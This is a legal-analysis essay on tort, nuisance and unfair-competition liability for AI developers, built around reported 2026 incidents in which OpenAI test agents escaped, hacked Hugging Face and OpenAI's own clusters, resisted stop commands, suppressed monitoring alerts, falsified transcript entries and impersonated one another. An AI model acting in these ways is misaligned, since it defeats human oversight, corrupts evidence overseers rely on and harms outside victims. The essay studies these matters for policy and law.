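Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. The release also creates a 1% chance of a single accident that costs one victim $20 million, so CT is $200,000. If the accident happens, CP is $20 million, which is 100 times CT. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The victim's punitive damages are therefore $10 million × 100, or $1 billion. Before release, the developer has a 1% chance of paying that $1 billion, so its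 expected punitive damages are $10 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

Weil (2024) uses a simpler calculation in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In its example, a hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. This makes the developer bear the whole risk only if the accident that harmed the participants was certain to happen. If its probability was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to cover the full risk.

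EP matters because a developer might otherwise prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In the freight case, a backup would have protected the clinic's files but would not have made the agent easier to stop. A stop command that the agent couldn't interfere with would have reduced both risks. The clinic should therefore receive higher punitive damages if a better stop command was the sensible way to prevent its loss.

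### Objections to the proposal

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. The $1 billion award is 50 times the victim's loss, and Weil's trial participants would receive 200 times theirs. The Court had upheld an award of 526 times the loss in *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) it explained that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring others. People other than the claimant would bear nearly all the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

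Weil suggests in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a statute might satisfy the Supreme Court by giving companies clear notice. But notice alone would not overcome the Court's objection in *Philip Morris*. Weil does not expect courts to make the change themselves, and admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. Weil argues that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as juries do not consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Regulators would have to make similar estimates, and do so before anything had gone wrong. But juries' errors may not cancel out. A jury that puts the chance of catastrophe 100 times too high would turn the $1 billion award into $100 billion, which the developer may be unable to pay, while a jury that puts it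 100 times too low would award $10 million. The average that developers pay would then be too low.

The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula that would increase damages with each warning sign on a checklist. Weil considers that formula arbitrary, but would accept a statutory formula that tracked the risk well enough.

It is also hard to tell whether an escape was a near miss. OpenAI could argue that its agents acted only to pass a test, and that nothing suggests they would have caused a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer may have risked little if it had good reason to be confident that its system's aims were narrow, but doubts that many could show this. Hugging Face could reply that the agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and that Weil lists resistance to shutdown among the signs of uninsurable risk. The jury would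 have to guard against hindsight, because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. An accident can still help experts decide which disasters to examine.

The proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, as Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, acknowledges. The table keeps the one-in-a-million catastrophe from the earlier example and changes only the chance of the smaller accident:

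| Chance of the smaller accident | Smaller accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100 billion |

If warnings are rare, the awards become too large to collect. This is most likely with a scheming model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. Weil thinks these cases may need other policies, such as requiring a regulator's approval before release.

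Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful products applies here too. In Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that tort law should play only a subsidiary role to regulation, which they would choose if they had to pick one of the two. Weil replies that liability should slow a release only when the release's expected harm approaches its benefits, and that governments can reward socially valuable work directly through grants and prizes.

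### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability and punitive damages will not deter a developer that expects to go bankrupt before it has to pay, or whose leaders do not believe in the danger. Weil would therefore require insurance before a company trains or deploys an advanced model. A regulator would set the amount of coverage according to the harm the model could do, and the company could proceed only if it found a policy it could afford or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would have reason to ask whether customers' AI agents can alter their own stop commands.

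Insurance cover may be too small. Weil told AXRP that policies tended to be capped at around $10 billion, although his paper assumes that insurers could cover $1 trillion. California and New York also generally forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so those states would have to change their laws or make developers set aside their own money.

Many insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) reports a warning from the reinsurer Swiss Re about "silent AI", meaning AI risks that ordinary policies cover without mentioning them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Lost data was already a common exclusion, but with such a clause, the freight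 company's policy might not pay even if its agent had injured someone.

Some insurers sell separate AI cover. The Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, for example, offers a policy for risks such as copyright infringement by generative AI. *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Aioi Nissay Dowa staff helped to write the paper, so they have a commercial interest in these recommendations. Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory insurance is stronger for AI agents than for self-driving cars, because the losses from agents vary much more between companies.

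Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Trout (2024) draws on this history in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* to argue that compulsory insurance and clear rules on who is liable would direct money toward modelling risks and designing safer systems. Weil objects to capping AI developers' liability because it would relieve them of the largest risks. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable model safe.

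A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly pay damages that one of them could not afford. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use computing power and AI revenue. Neither is a good indicator of whether a model accepts shutdown, so two developers of the same size might pay the same amount even if only one of them has a model that resists it.

### Fault, no fault and the incentive to accept shutdown

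Suppose a developer's agents defy stop commands ten times a year, and each failure costs outsiders $3 million. Research costing $5 million would halve the failures. Under strict liability, the research would save the developer $15 million a year in damages, which is more than it costs.

Under negligence, a court that cannot tell good alignment work from bad will probably ask whether the developer followed established practice. A developer that did so owes nothing whether or not it did further alignment research, so it has no legal reason to fund that research. Strict liability therefore gives developers more reason to improve the model itself, provided that victims can trace their losses to the model and recover them. The advantage is much smaller for a stop mechanism outside the model, because a court can understand that precaution and find a developer negligent for omitting it.

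The essay against strict liability proposes keeping liability based on fault but requiring the developer to prove that it was careful. It argues that courts already handle difficult engineering and medical evidence, and that it is unfair to hold a company liable when it did everything it could. A commenter replied that someone has to bear the loss, and the victim is no more to blame than the developer. If courts cannot judge alignment work, a developer that has to prove it was careful will usually lose, so the result would be close to strict liability.

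As a participant in the no-fault discussion pointed out, strict liability also weakens the incentive that negligence law gives developers to test less. Weil's punitive damages would partly restore that incentive, because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A developer that found shutdown resistance in its tests and released the model anyway could owe far more than one that never tested for it, unless the jury decided that a careful company would have done so. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer could refuse to cover an untested model.

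## Public nuisance and unfair competition suits

A damages claim needs a victim willing to bring it. Hugging Face chose not to sue, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports. In July 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power to help researchers build security tools.

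The law gave Delangue little reason to act, since Hugging Face might have recovered none of its cleanup costs. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny.

The first suits over escaped agents came from LASST, other advocacy groups and two states. The agents did not hack the advocacy groups, so the groups can claim little in damages, but California law lets them seek an injunction if they have lost even a little money or property. A state attorney general can sue to protect the public without having lost anything, and can subpoena documents before suing. An injunction also suits the plaintiffs' aims better than damages, because OpenAI could pay Hugging Face's cleanup bill and still run its next test in the same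 way.

### The four suits

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Sued 1 June; requested a temporary injunction 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, product liability, gross negligence, misrepresentation | No new models without independent guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT |
| LASST | 29 September | OpenAI | California's Unfair Competition Law | No unauthorized access to computers |
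| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | California's Unfair Competition Law | A halt to further development |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law | Abatement, an injunction and civil penalties |

As of late November 2026, no rulings are known in these cases, so the plaintiffs' claims about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations except where OpenAI has admitted them.

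Florida's case began before the attack and was originally about ChatGPT's users. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the state's claim that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier returned to court in Highlands County in September. His new request cites OpenAI systems that broke into outside servers and government websites, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order he requested would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

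A Florida court generally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Such an admission may help show danger, but the state must also connect the injunction to the claims in its June complaint. Because that complaint is about harm to users, it naturally supports keeping minors off ChatGPT, but it is a weaker basis for stopping the training of new models, much of which presumably happens outside Florida.

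LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI denies that the suit has any merit and says it has taken a series of actions since the attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

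LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, whether directly or through agents. Whitmer hopes such an order would make developers change how they build and test models. But if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI knew, the company could say it had obeyed the order. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair business practices in general, which may be too vague to enforce. An order requiring specific containment measures would be more effective.

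The four groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. It also cites warnings by the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

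This suit asks for the most, since it aims to halt further development at all five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Judging by the press reports the complaint cites, the incidents that open it involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the groups will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX. Meta, at least, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing. A judge may also doubt that a court should decide whether an entire industry continues its research.

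California's case is narrower and more detailed. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during tests, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI also allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) included no response from the company on the day of the filing. On 22 November, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

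In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Delangue had called it "an unprecedented event", a description OpenAI could quote in its defence. The state's account is closer to that of security researchers who blamed a badly configured test environment, a view TechSpot also reports.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. California's Civil Code defines nuisance broadly, including harm to health and obstruction of the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Section 3494, on which Bonta relies, allows authorized public bodies to abate (remove or stop) a public nuisance.

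The state can sue over a public nuisance without presenting an injured victim. A private person can sue only if the nuisance injured that person in some special way. Hugging Face could probably meet this requirement, but LASST would struggle to, which may be why LASST relies on unfair competition instead. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier private suit in federal court that combined nuisance, product liability and negligence claims against OpenAI.

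California first has to identify the public right at stake. Bonta argues in the complaint that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI can respond that its agents broke into particular systems, and that each owner's right to keep intruders out is private. Many private rights do not necessarily add up to a public right. The state's better argument is that the danger was general, because agents with internet access might have attacked almost anyone online.

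The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. The California Supreme Court stated this test in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), where it upheld an injunction against gang members who had taken over a San Jose neighbourhood. A court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. Testing a model's hacking ability has social value, but the test is harder to defend if the model can reach the internet and no monitor is working.

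Next, the state has to connect the nuisance to OpenAI. Under California law, a defendant can be liable for creating a nuisance or helping to create it, even if it does not own the affected property. Because OpenAI launched the agents, the state can treat the testing programme as the nuisance, without having to treat the agents' break-in as the company's own act. OpenAI's knowledge may still matter, but it is enough that the company knew the tests were dangerous, and the warnings in May and June are good evidence that it did.

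Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law should extend beyond its traditional uses:

| Case | Alleged nuisance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island lead paint (2008) | Lead pigment in homes | Rejected: no public right, and the makers no longer controlled the pigment |
| California lead paint (2017) | Promotion of lead paint for use inside homes | Largely upheld; the companies later settled for $305 million |
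| Oklahoma opioids (2021) | Johnson & Johnson's marketing of painkillers | Rejected: the state supreme court reversed a $465 million order |
| San Francisco opioids (2022) | Walgreens filling suspicious prescriptions | A federal judge found the pharmacy chain liable |

The rejected claims concerned lawful products the defendants had already sold. The Oklahoma court stressed that Johnson & Johnson could not control how people used its drugs after sale. OpenAI ran the servers, set the task and could have ended the tests at any time, so it is closer to Walgreens, whose own pharmacies failed to investigate warning signs. Florida's original nuisance claim looks more like the rejected cases because it concerns a product in users' hands. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls that approach unusual.

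The California lead paint case helps Bonta most because it is from the same state. But the companies there had promoted paint for a use they knew was hazardous, and the paint was still on the walls. OpenAI can argue that its agents have left Hugging Face and that it has since improved its sandboxes, so nothing remains to abate. Bonta answers that the nuisance is the continuing practice of unsafe testing. That answer would be stronger if the state showed that some of the other alleged losses of control came after OpenAI improved its sandboxes.

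If the state wins, the court could order abatement measures such as isolating test networks or keeping monitors running. Courts can also order defendants to pay for abatement. In the lead paint case, the trial court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing paint, before an appeal reduced the number of homes covered. A fund to help outsiders secure their computers against escaped agents would greatly extend that remedy, though it would fit Bonta's complaint that the public is bearing the cost.

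### How unfair competition law borrows other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. California Attorney General Bonta's office has used the statute alongside specific provisions of the Civil Code in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a suit over computer code for printing guns.

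LASST borrows section 502, California's hacking statute. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under that section, and the agents never entered LASST's systems. But the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff borrow a statute that it could not enforce directly. The plaintiff must still prove every element of that statute, so LASST has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

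A claim that a practice is "unfair" does not require a violation of another law. LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and contrasts this with a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to prioritize cyber defence. California courts have used several tests of unfairness. Some weigh the harm against the defendant's reasons, which would make the case resemble a negligence argument, but without the rule against recovering purely financial loss. Others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already adopted. LASST could then point to the policy behind the hacking law, even if it cannot prove a violation.

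Although the Unfair Competition Law is flexible, it limits a private plaintiff to an injunction and sometimes restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took). Damages are not available, so Hugging Face could not use the law to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines.

### Is diverted staff time enough?

Before 2004, anyone could sue under California's unfair competition law on behalf of the public. Lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations, and voters changed the rule. Private plaintiffs, unlike public prosecutors, must now have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

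LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the attack to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it has given three briefings. The closest precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that such costs can be enough to let an organization sue, because staff time is worth money and the association could have used it for something else.

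Under the Court's conditions, the organization must have spent the time to protect a genuine mission that it already had, and that time must be separate from the lawsuit and preparation for it. The smaller number of hours probably doesn't matter much, since the law sets no minimum loss. The second condition is a greater risk for LASST because its work includes bringing lawsuits. OpenAI will want to know whether the same people wrote the briefings and the complaint, and when they started planning to sue. Timesheets from July and August could decide whether the case continues.

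The four groups must meet the same test, and presumably must trace some loss to each company they are suing. They have good reason to prefer a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot establish standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a policy, but that decision does not bind California courts applying state law.

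### How the penalties could add up

California can also seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs cannot do. The statute does not define a single violation, so the total depends mainly on what the judge counts. The figures below are maximums, and the number of readers is invented:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
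| The attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action in Hugging Face's timeline | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The judge may set a much lower amount per violation after considering how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was and what the defendant can afford. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. The total can still be large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications.

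The penalties for the attack itself would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size, unless the judge counts each action as a separate violation. OpenAI's public statements could cost it much more. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes violations where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. At the maximum, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion.

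### Misleading claims about safety

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. If OpenAI said this while it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, the statement could be misleading, and the claim could succeed even if no agent had ever escaped. Liability would rest on what people at OpenAI wrote or approved, so a court would not have to decide whose act the attack was.

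The mental element is also easier to satisfy. Under the "fraudulent" part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anybody believed the claim. Florida's separate count of fraudulent misrepresentation (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) is harder to prove because fraud ordinarily requires a knowingly or recklessly false statement on which somebody relied.

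Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, but the introduction to Bonta's complaint mostly paraphrases them. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, but a court can check a statement that monitors watch every internal test. OpenAI could also argue that its promises applied only to the products it sells, which did have the filters and monitors missing from the July tests. The state would then have to show that ordinary readers would have understood the promises to cover research too.

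OpenAI may claim that the First Amendment protects its writing about safety as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its products. By that reasoning, a description of OpenAI's own sandbox looks like commercial speech, while a prediction about the future of AI does not.

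The four groups' complaint shows a tension between the two kinds of claim. The groups quote the companies' frank warnings as evidence that the companies know the danger, whereas Bonta accuses OpenAI of false reassurance. Openly warning that it may lose control of its models helps a company answer a charge of deception, but makes it harder to answer a charge that it carried on despite knowing the danger.

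Suppose the developer in the freight case advertised that its agent always stops on command, although its own tests had shown otherwise. The freight company could sue under California law if it had relied on the advertisement, and might recover some of its licence fee. The clinic could not bring that claim because it never read the advertisement. Winning the claim would not make the agent easier to stop, because the developer could comply by withdrawing the promise and leaving the model unchanged.

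## Proving what happened when the system altered the record

If the freight company sued over that advertisement, it would have to prove that the agent had not stopped on command. The clinic would have to prove that the agent, rather than an employee or a failing disk, overwrote its files. Both would rely mainly on logs, the records that computer systems automatically keep of their activity. Courts tend to trust such records. English law has long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption helped prosecutors use figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon to convict hundreds of people who ran post office branches.

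Horizon's errors were accidental, but an agent that undermines oversight may falsify its log or omit things from it. The victim may have no other account of what the agent did.

### How the agents falsified their records

Each agent in the Hugging Face attack left a transcript of its actions, their results and its written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts and found falsified actions in at least 96, or roughly 7%. Some agents could make the transcript show one action while they carried out another. The investigators' first search for deception missed this practice. Every case they found was an obvious, small-scale test, but they warn that more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect.

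Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempts up to 13 July, when their study period ended, but could not rule them out. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the machines that held the message board, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board on 20 July.

Other gaps had more ordinary causes. Most transcripts were missing some activity, often because the agent's computing environment had reset. To measure the gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had sent each one. They found it for 93 and could name a likely author for six more. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

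Even the names on the message board were unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one apparently accepted a signature without checking it.

A lack of alerts may also prove little. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

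### Using a model to analyse the evidence

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which often ran to millions of words or word fragments each. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

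The model's judgment was also a problem. Its summary of how one agent had labelled a malicious change "isolated diagnostics" did not make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators had it review the episode again, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, most of which were attacking Hugging Face themselves.

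An expert witness who relied on such an analysis would face difficult questions about its method. Federal courts admit expert opinion only if it probably rests on reliable methods, and Wijk and colleagues' candour about their method would help the other side attack it. Using another company's model would remove the most obvious objection. Analysing this much material without any model would hardly be practical.

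### The burden of proof and destroyed evidence

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case it normally rests on the claimant, so the clinic could lose because the agent had falsified the only log. In a criminal trial, doubts about the log could be enough for an acquittal. A false log can also hurt a careful company. If the agent erased the record of the stop command, the freight company might struggle to show that its employee had sent one.

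American courts can penalize a party that lets evidence be lost, but the rules are written as if a person lost it. The federal rule on electronic evidence applies only if the party expected a lawsuit and so should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace it. The judge may then order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party only after also finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

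Suppose the freight company's agent deletes its log entries as it finishes the job. Nobody yet expects a lawsuit, so the company probably has no duty to preserve anything. Even if it had that duty, no person intended to deprive the clinic of evidence.

California's suit against OpenAI is in state court, where a statute generally protects parties that lose electronic information through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system, such as a program that deletes old emails. A company might claim the same protection for an agent that deleted its own logs. The clinic would reply that falsifying evidence is not routine, and the company would have difficulty arguing otherwise.

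The rules work better once a company knows about an incident. From then on, a developer that leaves its logs accessible to the same agents has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. But unless the developer intended the logs to be lost, a federal judge could do little more than let the jury hear about the loss.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which demands documents about the attack, has a similar gap. For every destroyed document, OpenAI must identify "the person(s) responsible" and give the date, manner and reason. The subpoena defines a person as a human being or an organization, so under a literal reading OpenAI could not name an AI agent. OpenAI must also report any new loss immediately, which is probably more useful to investigators.

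### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU's new product liability directive leaves the basic burden on the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Chambers' *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to a public consultation before the reform called the burden of proof an obstacle.

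The private customer whose family photographs the freight company's agent overwrote must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, since she could do little with a million lines of log entries.

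The directive then lets the court presume certain facts, though the developer can rebut each presumption:

| What the customer shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence as ordered | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The agent was defective |
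| The agent was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If the agent destroyed the log, the developer could say that it had nothing to disclose, and the first presumption might not apply. But disabling its stop command and overwriting a stranger's photographs may well count as an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, the customer could rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Under the directive's recitals, machine learning is an example of the complexity that can justify this presumption, and a claimant should not have to explain how the AI system works.

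These presumptions avoid the main weakness of the American rules, because the customer doesn't have to show that anyone meant to lose the evidence. They don't help the clinic or Hugging Face, whose losses fall outside the directive.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the product liability directive's recitals, a court should presume that a system is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

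The EU AI Act may not require the provider of the freight company's agent to build in any logging, because the agent is probably not high-risk. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but victims generally have three years to bring a product liability claim. Article 12 does not expressly require providers to store the log where the system cannot alter it.

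### American discovery and tamper-evident logs

American claimants can usually obtain more material than European ones. In discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, as long as the requests are proportionate to the case. England and Ireland also have extensive disclosure, but many EU countries have had very limited rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But discovery does not normally reduce the claimant's burden of proof. The main exception is when a company defies a court order, because the judge can then treat disputed facts as established.

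Getting the documents may not be enough to prove what happened. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A veterinary clinic could not spend that much to recover four months of patient files.

Yao would make the log of an agent's interactions the main evidence in these cases. A court would use it to check whether a person had set an objective, whether a chain of steps connected that objective to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it should have asked for approval first. These checks work only if the log is accurate, so Yao's standard of care includes tamper-evident records, which nobody can change without leaving a trace. One common method adds a code to each entry, calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code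 in the next one.

If the log was missing or selective, Yao would let the court draw an inference against the company that controlled it, or make that company disprove the claim. Either rule would give the company a strong reason to protect its logs from its own agents, even if nobody there intended to lose any records.

Tamper-evident logs would not have stopped the successful falsifications in the Hugging Face attack. The agents created false entries rather than changing old ones, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved those along with the true ones. A separate system that the agent cannot reach should therefore record the agent's actions. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents' preparations for falsifying an action remained visible in the transcripts, so a complete log could still have revealed that something was wrong.

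### Access to what the developer knows

So far, outsiders have learned about the attack mostly on terms that OpenAI agreed to. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced that behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything not already public and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

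Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They also objected that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation while controlling its terms. One critic wanted outsiders to have the kind of access American air crash investigators have.

Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and think the exercise set a good precedent. They took no payment and stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some decisions during editing and redaction.

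The critics' concern about time is reasonable. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which by OpenAI's estimate covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They learned that agents had successfully falsified actions only on that visit, when they had a nearly complete set. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the public might still think the transcripts were accurate.

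A court could go further than the investigators, for instance by ordering OpenAI to give access to the research model. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, and neither the investigators nor the company's own researchers could use it. That may preserve the model as evidence, but a claimant who wanted to repeat the test would probably need a court order.

State attorneys general can demand evidence before they sue, but the demand may itself lead to a dispute. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before suing. According to the article, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 losses of control.

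Boone reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to share information. OpenAI also pointed to the detailed reports it has published. Neither the statement nor the reports show whether it handed over everything the subpoenas required. No court is known to have ruled on that, but the lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain the records, and a judge would settle disputes about redactions.

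### Which records would decide a case

In the freight case, these records would matter most:

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show | Could the agent have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage access log | The storage company | Which account overwrote the files, and when | Probably not |
| Record of the stop command | The freight company | When the employee sent it | Possibly |
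| History of the stop setting | The freight company | What changed the setting, and who had allowed changes | Possibly |
| Agent's transcript | The freight company or the developer | The agent's actions and written reasoning | Possibly |
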